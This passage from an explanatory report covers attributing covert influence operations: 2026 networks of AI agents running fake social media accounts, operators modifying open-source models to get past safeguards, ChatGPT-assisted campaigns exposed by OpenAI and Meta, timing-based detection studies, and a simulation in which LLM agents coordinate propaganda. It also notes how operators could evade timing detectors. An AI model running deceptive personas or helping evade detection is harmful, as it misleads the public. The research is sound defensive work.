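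The ban makes it harder to test whether audience and topics can identify a covert advertiser. In the EU, genuine campaigners can no longer run declared political ads on Meta, so the lack of a declaration is weak evidence of who is behind an ad. Researchers have also lost a supply of openly labelled party ads to compare with covert ones. Capozzi's study could continue in Switzerland, which is outside the EU. In Germany, one of Doppelganger's main targets, researchers would have to use party ads from before October 2025 or search for newer political ads that Meta failed to recognise.

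## AI-run account networks exposed in 2026

In September 2026, the New York Times reported that Iranian and Chinese state-backed groups and two private Israeli firms had let AI agents run thousands of fake social media accounts. Of the known cases, these come closest to a fully AI-run operation. In most of the other networks that companies exposed in 2026, AI did part of the work, such as writing comments or editing articles, and people did the rest.

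No published study found so far has run an audience-and-topic model on any of these networks, so the judgements below about such a model are again inferences.

### Agents that opened their own accounts

The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that the operators modified Chinese open-source models to get around safeguards against this kind of manipulation. They then built hundreds of agents, which opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events. The Iranian network posed as Americans, according to the Israeli outlet Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* ("The new bot army", 2026).

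US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the networks to their operators, but outsiders have little evidence to check those findings against. Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, İran ve İsrail'in yapay zekayla sosyal medyada etki kampanyaları* (2026) notes that the Times relied on security researchers and on US officials who did not want to be named. Testing whether the Iranian accounts had a recognisable audience or topic mix would require a list of them, and none has turned up so far.

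It's also unclear how common such networks are. Meta wrote in August that it had not yet seen hostile groups use agents at scale. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study of Russian and Chinese activity on X by the company Two Six Technologies, found between 5,000 and 11,000 fake accounts for each country throughout 2024–2026. The accounts' posting fell by half over that period, and the company saw no widespread use of agents to open accounts.

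These findings are compatible with the Times's, since a few thousand agent-run accounts across four platforms could be both new and rare. Two Six Technologies can also only count accounts it recognises as fake. Kyle Crichton, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the Times that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user", and the count would miss any that did.

### IntelEye's accounts for and against Netanyahu

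Former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded the Tel Aviv company IntelEye. According to the Times, IntelEye used AI agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 accounts, aiming to manipulate discussion of Israel's coming election. Some posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

IntelEye co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that the company does not run influence campaigns and that this was "defensive research and testing" into how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models. But he confirmed that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, although only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. He also confirmed that the agents left comments to boost engagement, without much success.

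Posting on both sides fits the company's explanation, because someone testing whether agents can pass as Israelis needn't favour either side. It would also fit a firm with two clients, or an operator that wanted to inflame an argument, as the Internet Research Agency did. An investigator couldn't tell which explanation was right from the accounts' audiences and topics.

They would also be a poor way to find the accounts. If the model had one broad topic for the Israeli election, all 1,000 accounts would match one another, but they would also match much of the Israeli public. If it separated support for Netanyahu from opposition to him, it would probably split IntelEye's accounts into two groups and place each among genuine voters with the same opinion.

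Buying accounts also makes matching creation dates weaker evidence of a shared operator. A bought account's creation date depends on the seller, so two unrelated customers could end up with accounts from the same week. The supply of ready-made accounts may be large. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, which it believes were stock for later use.

### One Israeli operator and its clients

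Meta's August 2026 *Adversarial Threat Report* describes a network of 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Meta traced the network to individuals in Israel and believes it was an influence-for-hire operation with several clients.

The messages varied from country to country:

| Audience | Messages |
|---|---|
| France | Criticism of candidates before the 2026 municipal elections, anti-immigrant posts and claims about the "Islamization" of France |
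| United Kingdom and Australia | Anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim posts |
| Iran and Angola | Anti-government posts |
| Togo and Gabon | Partisan posts |
| United States | A small group of automated accounts aimed at New York City's mayoral campaign |

The method stayed much the same. The operators set up Pages and Instagram accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations, activists or civic groups. Clusters of automated accounts then commented on these main accounts' posts, using an AI company's API to write comments that fit each post. The comments made the posts look popular, which could lead the platform to show them to more people. The operators called this "Mother-Child".

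The operator seems to have used the same method for every client, while the audience and topics changed from one client to the next. A model that identifies authors by audience and topics would probably have reported several separate operators, as the earlier calculation for firms with many clients suggests.

It might not have grouped the accounts correctly by client either. Meta doesn't name the clients, and one client could have paid for the anti-immigrant posts in all three countries. Differences in audience would then split that client's accounts into three groups. A broad topic such as "criticism of the government" could also wrongly combine the Iranian and Angolan campaigns.

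It might have been more useful to look at which accounts the automated ones replied to. All the automated accounts in a campaign would have commented on the same main account, but so would its real followers. An account that commented for both the Gabonese and the Australian campaigns would be much harder to explain as a real follower, because few people follow local politics in both countries. Meta doesn't say whether the operators reused accounts across campaigns.

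The network's Instagram accounts had around 248,000 followers, but it spent only about $100 on ads. An outsider using Meta's Ad Library would therefore have had little or no audience profile to compare.

Similar methods can also suggest false links. Like IntelEye, this operator was in Israel, had roughly a thousand accounts and used AI comments to raise engagement. But no evidence found so far connects the two, and Meta doesn't list Israel as a target. Fake engagement is a common commercial service, so two unrelated firms could easily sell it the same way.

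Earlier influence-for-hire cases show that one operator's work can be varied. KQED's *OpenAI Thwarts Influence Operations by Russia, China and Israel* describes the Israeli firm Stoic, which used AI to produce articles, comments and invented personas. Some of its activity concerned elections in India. Meta banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

A year later, OpenAI (2025) described an operation that promoted a supposed African news brand and also made ads for what looked like Russian companies, including ads for unlicensed gambling. People interested in African politics have little in common with people looking for an online casino, so a tool that relied on audience and topics would have found almost nothing to connect the two.

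An operator can also separate its topics even without several clients. Meta removed 15 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages and 96 Instagram accounts that it linked to people in Iran and that were aimed mainly at Azerbaijan. The operators gave each of their invented media brands a single subject, such as criticism of the EU or religious content. They also assigned different staff and devices to different brands, which would have weakened the technical links between them.

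### "Dark Clark" and the reports to a superior

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) covers two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts. People ran both operations and used AI for some of the writing.

OpenAI calls the first operation "Dark Clark". Its operators were in Russia and used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports described the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform in Latin America that the operators apparently controlled through an invented person named Mia Clark.

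OpenAI inferred that the operators ran the centre, rather than merely observing it or working there, because the reports discussed wage scales and decisions about hiring and firing (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The centre's staff in Latin America, who produced most of its original content, seem not to have known that they were working for a Russian group.

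This arrangement would be hard for a model to recognise. If local people write for local readers, the centre's audience and much of its output may look like those of a genuine institute. Its repeated attacks on Ukraine's reputation might stand out, but some genuine institutes also view Ukraine negatively.

The operation's fakes also differed between countries. In Ecuador, the operators spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. In Bolivia, during anti-government protests, they released a fake recording in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. In Peru, they claimed to have emailed schools from a fake education-office address, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the nationalist Stepan Bandera.

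A model working from audience and topics might have linked the Peruvian and Ecuadorian fakes by their shared connection to Ukraine, but it would have had little reason to include the fake about Bolivian water. OpenAI had access to the operators' own ChatGPT activity. Huo (2026) writes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that OpenAI's reports gave details of campaigns not previously attributed to Russia.

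The operators' reports to their bosses are not entirely reliable, though. OpenAI warns that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. An investigator who believed every report would therefore make false links, as would a model that relied too heavily on topics.

OpenAI also had evidence from outside the operation. Stories matching the Peruvian claim appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and the Bolivian government denied the water story. OpenAI rated the operation 5 on the six-level Breakout Scale, and had never before disrupted an operation at that level. The scale measures how far an operation spreads, but not how many people believe its fakes.

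OpenAI didn't attribute the operation to a particular Russian agency. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. That makes Politology a reasonable lead, but people also ask about organisations they don't work for.

### "Bogus Bylines" and other people's audiences

The second group of accounts came from Iran. The operators asked ChatGPT in Persian to improve long English articles and draft letters offering them to editors. They submitted the articles under the names of seven invented Western journalists, including Ervin B. Hoskins and Ericka Feusier. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists* (2026) reports that people in Iran or elsewhere in West Asia ran the supposed journalists' social media accounts.

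OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. Most were about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and their number grew after war broke out. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, a rough upper limit on how many readers it could reach directly through its page. Many of the articles drew few comments or reactions.

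An audience profile would have been misleading here. An article on a news site is read mostly by the site's usual readers, so a model that compared audiences would distinguish outlets rather than authors. Two of the invented journalists could appear to have different audiences because different outlets had published them. A real freelancer who covered the same war for the same outlets could match either of them.

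The operators also used ChatGPT to write social media comments in Persian and English. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that they often posted the comments only minutes apart. More than two dozen series of hostile Persian replies appeared under posts by Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain. Supporters of the Iranian government have their own reasons to attack that channel, so the timing is probably better evidence of a common operator than the choice of target.

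The comments had little reach. Most received only a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. In internal reports, the operators counted the views of the posts they had commented on as a measure of success, which OpenAI considers misleading. OpenAI rated the articles 4 on the Breakout Scale and the comments 2.

One byline, Michael Harrison, had already appeared in an Iranian campaign that Meta stopped in March. The name is common, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is more useful alongside the accounts' location and the similar articles.

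OpenAI had blocked all the ChatGPT accounts by August, yet the latest article appeared in October. The operators may have stockpiled articles or switched to another model. OpenAI thought the operation resembled the work of an influence-for-hire firm but couldn't identify the firm. If there was one, it may have other clients whose campaigns have nothing to do with Iran.

### What exposed each network

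The investigators' published explanations vary in detail, but none says that a match in audience and topics established who the operator was.

| Network | What AI did | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian and Chinese agent networks | Opened and ran accounts | Tracing by US intelligence agencies and security experts |
| IntelEye | Ran accounts | The same tracing, with partial confirmation from the firm |
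| Meta's Israeli network | Wrote automated comments | Meta's investigation of suspected coordinated activity in the region |
| "Dark Clark" | Wrote internal reports | The operators' use of ChatGPT |
| "Bogus Bylines" | Edited articles and wrote pitches and comments | The operators' use of ChatGPT, which led to the published articles |

All the networks in Meta's August report used generative AI, for anything from simple profile photos to automated production of text, images and video. Behavioural, technical and network signals still exposed them, and Meta describes these signals as "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI".

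One example is a network in Ukraine and Bulgaria that Meta linked to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria. Its operators used language models to write unique articles for their news sites, so they had the means to avoid repeating text, but one cluster of their accounts still posted identical messages in quick succession.

Meta's evidence shows that AI doesn't reliably hide a network, but it can't show how often AI succeeds in hiding one, because Meta can report only the networks it found. A report of ten networks would look the same whether Meta had missed two others or two hundred. Meta also has an interest in showing that its defences work.

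OpenAI's reports can't show how common AI is among influence operations, because everyone OpenAI bans for misusing ChatGPT has used AI. The reports may also over-represent operators who are willing to use an American company's chatbot to write to a superior.

### What an AI company, a platform and an outsider can see

| Evidence | AI company | Social media platform | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, drafts and internal reports | Yes, on its own service | No | Only after a leak |
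| Logins and payments | For its own service | For its own accounts and ads | No |
| Who saw the posts | No | Yes | Usually only totals, with more detail for some ads |
| Public posts, replies and their timing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An AI company can sometimes see an operator's plans before anything appears online. DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. Such a document may state the intended audience and topics, so nobody would have to infer them from posts.

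An AI company may not know which accounts publish the material its models generate, so it often needs a platform's help. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* reported on accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. OpenAI shared its information with Meta, which found 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts.

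Meta could also see how the operators had paid for about $6,400 of ads, which the ChatGPT accounts alone would not normally reveal. The payments were in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzals, an odd combination for a supposedly Israeli institute whose main audience was in France. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Jessica Brandt argues that AI companies should publish such findings as routinely as social media companies do, partly so that others can follow the leads.

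Outsiders can find networks too, especially when the timing of the accounts' activity is revealing. Schneier (2025), in *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran*, summarises an investigation by the research group Citizen Lab into more than 50 fake X profiles that urged Iranians to revolt. The network dated from 2023 but did almost nothing until January 2025, and its activity appeared partly synchronised with Israel's military campaign that June. Genuine opponents of the Iranian government address the same audience with the same message, but most of them would not have stayed silent for over a year before they started posting.

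Operators can avoid an AI company's scrutiny by running an open-source model on their own computers. Edelson (2026) points out in *מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד* ("Especially disturbing and dangerous"), an article on the Times investigation, that no company can then cut them off. An AI company would also have no prompts or internal reports to read. If "Dark Clark" had worked this way, OpenAI would have had to connect a consul in Ecuador, schools in Peru and a water company in Bolivia using only public material.

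## Posting routines compared with content across platforms

An outsider with only public posts can still see when each one appeared and whether it was a new post, a reply or a repost. To test how much those facts reveal, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Twitter's archives of accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, Iran, Venezuela and China, then used the models to look for the agency's accounts on Reddit. The training data included no examples of fake Reddit accounts.

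The agency is a good test because it had little reason to look the same on both sites. On Facebook, it had already posed as Texan secessionists and American Muslims from one office. On Reddit, its accounts were active in forums such as r/CryptoCurrency, r/funny and r/Bad_Cop_No_Donut, which is about police misconduct, according to figures from Schneider and colleagues.

### Turning timestamps into scores

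The simplest measurement is the hourly profile, the share of an account's activity in each hour of the day. This invented example uses four six-hour blocks in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) instead of 24 one-hour blocks to keep the arithmetic short.

| Account | 00–06 | 06–12 | 12–18 | 18–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Mother | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Student | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |

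The cosine similarity between posting routines is 0.98 for the teacher and mother accounts, and 0.47 for the teacher and student accounts. The higher figure is consistent with one office running both the teacher and mother accounts, which it does. But a real council clerk who only posts at work would match the teacher account just as well.

To judge individual accounts, Tian and Rizoiu gave a classifier the hourly profile and three other groups of features. These describe the account's weekly pattern (including how much busier it is on weekdays), the gaps between its actions, and its mix of posts, replies and reposts. They call the full set a "production signature" and the hourly part its "phase".

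Their other method, the policy score, also uses the order of an account's actions. It turns each action into one of 30 codes, which combine the type of action with one of ten ranges for the time since the previous action. One model learns to predict the next code for an operation's accounts, and another learns to predict it for ordinary accounts. An account's score is

r = average of log [ P(next code | operation's model) ÷ P(next code | ordinary model) ]

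Suppose an account makes two quick reposts, then a reply five hours later. The operation's model gives these actions probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10, and the ordinary model gives them 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20. The ratios are 2, 3 and 0.5, and the account's score is the average of their natural logs, 0.37. A positive score means the operation's model predicted the account's actions better.

This is a log-likelihood ratio, like the pair score for linking accounts. But it measures whether an account behaves more like a particular operation than like an ordinary user, and does not directly measure whether two accounts share an operator.

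### From Twitter to Reddit

Reddit had listed 944 accounts it suspected of belonging to the agency. Tian and Rizoiu recovered activity for 146 of them, and 96 of those had enough activity to test. The table gives AUCs for models trained on the agency's Twitter accounts or, in the "within Reddit" column, on its Reddit accounts. BLOC is an earlier method that encodes actions and pauses as strings of symbols. MPNet and XLM-R are language models that take the posts' text as input.

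| Model | Within Twitter | Within Reddit | Twitter to Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production signature | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.938 |
| Policy score | 0.998 | 0.926 | 0.63 |
| BLOC | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.918 |
| MPNet | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.812 |
| XLM-R | 0.989 | – | 0.764 |

Every method works well on the platform where it was trained, so the last column is the more useful comparison. The signature's score fell much less than the language models' scores did when they were tested on another platform. Versions of the signature that used only the hourly profile, or the hourly profile and the shape of the week, scored 0.924 and 0.907 respectively, hence the headline range of 0.90 to 0.94. The policy score did badly in the same test.

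The range somewhat overstates performance, because each figure is the better of two classifiers' scores. The hourly profile alone scored 0.852 with the weaker classifier. The timing features also clearly outperformed MPNet with only one of the two classifiers.

MPNet's score of 0.81 is still far better than guessing. Of the results here, it comes closest to testing topics, although MPNet also picks up wording and style. Tian and Rizoiu didn't measure audiences.

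Content detectors had looked more promising a few years earlier. In *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations*, Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaigns. They analyzed each post together with its link, using features such as the post's length, its timing, whether the link led to a news site, and how the post fitted with what others were sharing that month. The data covered 8,000 troll accounts and 7.2 million posts, and the method worked in almost all of 463 tests, according to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Tracking Misinformation Campaigns in Real-Time Is Possible, Study Shows* (2020).

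According to the same summary, no stable set of characteristics identified every campaign. For example, Russian trolls often linked to far-right sites in early 2016, but a year later they were identifiable by the odd way they linked to political sites. The classifiers needed recent examples of a known campaign, and they did worse the further ahead they had to predict. When Tian and Rizoiu rebuilt the method and moved it from Twitter to Reddit, its AUC was 0.743.

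Detectors also transfer poorly from one operator to another. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports that detectors using text, the way posts spread, or both had F1 scores of 0.84–0.92 on the state actor they were trained on, but only 0.52–0.55 on a different one.

### What carried over, and what didn't

Posting hours contributed most to identifying the agency's accounts. On both sites, these accounts were busiest during Moscow office hours, while ordinary accounts followed less regular daily patterns.

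The agency's accounts posted more than ordinary accounts on Twitter but less than ordinary accounts on Reddit, so ranking Reddit accounts by posts per day gave an AUC of 0.125, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. The length of the gaps between actions didn't help much either, and adding it to the timing features made the results worse.

The action mix alone had an AUC of 0.951, higher than the full signature's 0.938, but this result is harder to interpret. The agency's Reddit accounts mostly started threads and the ordinary accounts mostly commented, so any model that had learned to associate original posts with an operation would do well. Models trained on three of the four operations scored 0.94, while the one trained on the Chinese operation scored 0.06, meaning it almost always ranked ordinary accounts as more likely to belong to an operation. Removing the action mix lowered the full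 signature's AUC to 0.863, so some of the signature's success may depend on the jobs these particular accounts were doing.

Posting volume could also have distorted the hourly profiles. An account with five posts can be active in at most five different hours, so a model that appears to recognise office workers might only be recognising accounts that post little. To control for this, Tian and Rizoiu compared the agency's accounts with sets of 161 and 168 ordinary accounts that had posted similar amounts, drawn from a pool of 643. A version of the model that used hours and weekdays still scored 0.83 or 0.91 after matching, depending on the classifier.

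The matching was coarse, though, and didn't remove geographic differences. The ordinary Twitter accounts came from a mostly Western, English-language sample. The model may have learned partly to distinguish Moscow's daytime hours from America's. If so, a genuine Reddit user in Moscow or Nairobi would look suspicious.

The agency may also have chosen its hours to suit its audience. Schneider and colleagues found that its Reddit accounts were most active between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC. They suggest that the aim was to reach Americans in the morning, but those hours are also mid-afternoon in Moscow.

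A comparison on Twitter favours the office explanation. The agency's English-language accounts posted at nearly the same hours as its Russian-language accounts (a cosine similarity of 0.99), and their hours were less similar to those of ordinary Twitter accounts (0.85). The agency's 28 accounts that used Black Lives Matter hashtags seemed to keep hours closer to those of ordinary accounts (0.94) than to those of the Russian-language accounts (0.83), but with so few accounts the difference could be chance.

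### How many innocent people the model flags

Tian and Rizoiu set a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary Reddit accounts. At that threshold, the full signature caught 68% of the agency's accounts with one classifier and 43% with the other. If 1% of accounts belonged to the operation, only 8% to 12% of the flagged accounts would belong to it.

The ordinary accounts that the model flagged were typically four times as active on weekdays as at weekends, compared with 1.1 times for the rest. They probably belonged to people who use Reddit at work.

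When Tian and Rizoiu applied the threshold to the other platform, Twitter, it flagged 99% of ordinary accounts. An investigator could still rank accounts on a new platform by score, but would need a sample of genuine accounts from that platform before choosing a threshold.

### Recognising an account from its first few actions

Schneider and colleagues studied only Reddit, and looked at what accounts did next in a given situation. After someone replies to it, for instance, an account might reply back, wait, or start a new thread. They described each account by a table showing the probability of each of six actions in each of 12 situations, and trained a classifier on the tables.

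The best version had an F1 score of 94.9%, averaged over fake and ordinary accounts, while a text-based classifier scored 91.2%. The gap was much wider after only three actions, when a simple version based on counts scored 91.4% and a text-based classifier scored 74.2%. The agency's accounts often started several threads in a row as their first actions, which newcomers rarely do.

The method still uses a little content, because a language model labels each reply as agreement, disagreement or neither. The scores come from tests with equal numbers of fake and ordinary accounts. With ten actions per account, the best version caught 89% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary accounts. At those rates, about 8% of the flagged accounts would be fake in the full sample, where the agency's accounts made up 0.8%.

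The agency's accounts didn't all behave alike, which makes them harder to link. A clustering algorithm divided the 99 accounts into three groups. Fifty mostly started threads, 31 mostly commented on other people's threads, and 18 resembled ordinary users. A tool that linked accounts with similar habits might have reported three operators.

The classifier consistently missed three accounts. One of them spent 77.5% of its actions replying to other people's comments, as an ordinary user might. Schneider and colleagues saw no clear sign of propaganda in the three accounts' posts. The accounts may have been used as cover, or Reddit may have listed them by mistake.

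Schneider and colleagues also simulated hijacked accounts, whose early history comes from a real person. When half of the history was genuine, the behavioural method did no better than the text method. This result matters for detecting operators who buy old accounts, as IntelEye did.

### Detecting an operation without identifying it

Tian and Rizoiu's policy scores detected operations on Twitter well, including operations the policies hadn't been trained on. A policy trained on any one of the four operations ranked accounts from the other three above ordinary accounts, with AUCs of 0.96 to 1.0. The scores were much worse at distinguishing one operation from another. When a policy had to rank its own operation's accounts above another's, the AUCs ran from 0.24 to 0.80. The Venezuelan policy scored a randomly chosen Internet Research Agency account higher than a randomly chosen Venezuelan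 one about three times out of four.

When a score compares an operation with ordinary users, a policy trained on one operation can easily score another operation's accounts higher than those it was trained on. Suppose quick reposts make up 10% of ordinary accounts' actions, 40% of operation V's and 70% of operation W's. A policy trained on V adds log(0.4 ÷ 0.1), or 1.39, for every quick repost, and log(0.6 ÷ 0.9), or −0.41, for every other action. A typical V account then averages 0.31 per action and a typical W account averages 0.85. W's accounts score higher because they are even less like ordinary users than V's are.

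Comparing V directly with W fixes this. A quick repost now counts as log(0.4 ÷ 0.7), which is negative. The V account averages 0.19, while the W account averages −0.18. When Tian and Rizoiu compared the real operations directly in the same way, the AUCs for telling two of them apart rose to between 0.80 and 0.98.

But the fix requires known accounts from both operations. Like the Swiss classifier, it is closed-set, and an investigator who has found a new network has nothing to train it on. The archives also cover different years and kinds of work, so a model might separate two of them for reasons unrelated to who ran them.

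Hourly profiles had the same problem. One model trained on the agency's posting hours couldn't distinguish its accounts from Iranian ones (0.52), and it ranked accounts from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, above the agency's own (0.32). The GRU result isn't surprising, since the two organisations share a time zone and working day. A more flexible classifier did better on both comparisons.

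Tian and Rizoiu tested whether two Russian operations differed in anything besides when they posted. They paired Russian-language accounts from the agency with similar accounts from another Russian network, Current Policy. In 2016, the typical gap between posts differed by 62 minutes between the two groups. The difference shrank to 18 minutes after they also matched the accounts on their mix of actions, so much of the apparent difference between the organisations came from what the accounts were doing. They found no clear difference in 2017.

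The most direct test of linking accounts across platforms compared agency accounts that used the same name on Twitter and Reddit. There were twenty such pairs, but only six had enough data. The posting routines within these pairs were not significantly more alike than those of randomly matched accounts (p = 0.549). For one account, 99% of posts on Twitter were original, compared with only 16% on Reddit. Six pairs are too few to rule out a weak resemblance, but the result doesn't support linking individual accounts by their routines.

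Routines can also change. The six busiest hours accounted for 55% of the Chinese accounts' activity through 2017, 83% in 2018 and 99% in 2019. Some of this shift came from new accounts, but the old accounts changed their routines too. An investigator who had learned the operation's hours in 2017 would have needed to update them.

### Telegram channels that post together

Two accounts can post during the same hours every day without ever posting at the same moment, so Tian and Rizoiu also looked for groups that post together. They took public Telegram channels from 2024, grouped those that forwarded messages from at least three of the same sources, and then studied only the channels' original posts. Nobody has established which of these channels, if any, belong to an influence operation, whereas researchers who plant a campaign in Telegram data know what belongs to it.

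They counted each group's posts in ten-minute windows and measured how much the total varied from one window to the next. Channels that post together produce some crowded windows and many empty ones. For comparison, they shifted each channel's timeline by a random number of whole weeks, which preserves its weekly habits but breaks up any coordination. The statistic is

S = variance of the real totals ÷ average variance of the shifted totals

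For two channels that each posted in half of all windows, S would be 1 if their posting times were independent and 2 if they always posted in the same windows.

For 23 channels connected with Iranian news outlets, S was 1.48, against an average of 1.11 for sets of political channels with similar volumes. In one-minute windows it was only 1.10. The channels tended to publish within a few minutes of each other, and Tian and Rizoiu think a common news feed explains this better than automated simultaneous posting.

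News could explain much of this shared timing. After Iran's missile attack of 13 April 2024, the group's original posts rose to 13.5 times their usual rate, and the statistic doesn't account for channels reacting to the same event. Most of these channels also posted at the same time as similar outsiders almost as often as with one another. But one group of channels that advertised each other posted together far more than with outsiders. That is better evidence of organisation, but it doesn't show who was organising the posting or whether the purpose was political.

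Looking at the channels one by one would not have revealed this. The timing model from Twitter, at a threshold set on Reddit, flagged 10 of the 23 channels but two-thirds of a comparison group of verified channels.

### If AI agents can post at any hour

All the known operation accounts in these studies date from 2020 or earlier, before anyone could have run them with language-model agents. Any claim about how agents would change the results is therefore an inference.

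The posting hours carried over from Twitter to Reddit because people had to come to work, a constraint AI agents don't have. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) repeats the usual expectation that automated accounts post evenly around the clock while people post mostly during their waking hours. An even spread would itself be suspicious, but an operator can easily avoid it by telling the agents to keep the hours of an office worker in Ohio. The Internet Research Agency would have needed a night shift to do the same. A model trained on posts that followed Moscow office hours would then probably rank the agents among ordinary Americans.

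Some evidence on how agents behave comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that activates them at fixed intervals, every 30 minutes by default (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026, *Form Without Function*). Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for this regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours would score 0. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li takes as a sign that they ran on their own. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which Li attributes to people prompting them.

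The second inference is weaker than the first, because agents can evidently post quite irregularly even when nobody is trying to disguise them. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may also post off schedule because someone mentioned it, it hit a usage limit, or its owner shut the laptop. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular gaps in the posting of 99 of the 100 most active agents. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the forum's posts fell within six hours of the day, compared with a quarter if posts were spread evenly.

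A fixed rhythm could also produce false links. If two unrelated operators both left OpenClaw on its default setting, their agents would have the same timing. On Moltbook, one change to the instructions that agents download halved the number of daily posts, although the agents belonged to thousands of people. An investigator who didn't know about the change might have mistaken them for a huge coordinated network.

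Timing across a group may remain a more useful signal than the daily profile, because agents that share a server all stop when it fails. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, and owners had to log their agents back in by hand. Li found that irregular agents made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, far above their usual share, presumably because their owners were paying attention.

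If 100 supposedly unconnected accounts all stopped posting one night and resumed at nine o'clock Moscow time, that would be a much better clue that one operator ran them than a shared opinion about wind farms. The investigator would first have to rule out an outage at a cloud company or AI provider, which could stop the agents of many unrelated customers at once. An operator who knew that investigators look for this pattern could bring the accounts back at random times over several days.

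## AI-written campaigns in simulation and in real Telegram data

No list of the accounts in the agent-run networks exposed in 2026 has turned up so far, so researchers who want to test detectors on AI-written campaigns have to create the campaigns themselves. That way, they know exactly which accounts belong to each campaign. But they also need ordinary accounts to mix in with the campaign's, and the results can change completely depending on whether the ordinary accounts are real.

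### Ten agents with a candidate to promote

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a small simulation of X with 50 users, all run by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 leaned towards the campaign's side and half against it. In each of 50 rounds, agents saw up to 100 recommended posts and could post, reply, repost or stay silent.

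The team ran the simulation under three conditions:

- **Shared goal.** The campaign agents knew the aim but not who else was working towards it.
- **Known teammates.** Each agent also had the names of the others.
- **Collective planning.** Every five rounds, the agents also reviewed their results in private and each made three suggestions. A separate coordinating agent then sent the five most popular ideas back to all of them.

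| | Shared goal | Known teammates | Collective planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network density | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Text similarity | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Similarity of reposts | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% | – |

Network density is the share of possible links within a group that occurred, where a link is one agent replying to or reposting another. Text similarity compares the meaning of two agents' posts, and the next row compares which posts they reposted. The figures are averages over ten runs. An earlier version by Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), under the same title, used three runs per condition and found similar results.

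The finding that attracted the most attention, that knowing one's teammates had nearly the same effect as planning together, is true of how much the agents interacted but less true of what they promoted. When agents knew their teammates but had no planning sessions, density rose just as much, and their comments to one another became almost as positive. However, knowing their teammates produced only about a fifth of the increase in text similarity that planning did, and about two-fifths of the increase in similar reposts and in hashtag use.

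*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) describes the agents in one condition as simply learning who their teammates were. But their instructions also included an order to coordinate actively and the statement that "coordination is not optional". Some of the effect may therefore come from the order rather than from knowing their teammates.

In the shared-goal condition, agents that knew nothing about one another still wrote posts with a similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for ordinary agents. So most of the resemblance came from the shared goal rather than from coordination. A tool that linked accounts by the content of their posts would have been right to link these ten, because one operator had instructed them all, but it would have had much the same reason to link ten independent supporters of the candidate. The published baseline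 gives a single figure for all ordinary agents, so it doesn't show how closely the candidate's genuine supporters resembled the campaign.

The study also reports "audience diversity", which measures how evenly the replies and reposts an agent received were spread among the ordinary users who responded to it. This barely changed (0.62, 0.62 and 0.61). Two agents with entirely different audiences could have the same score, so it isn't an audience profile.

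### What a simulation this small can show

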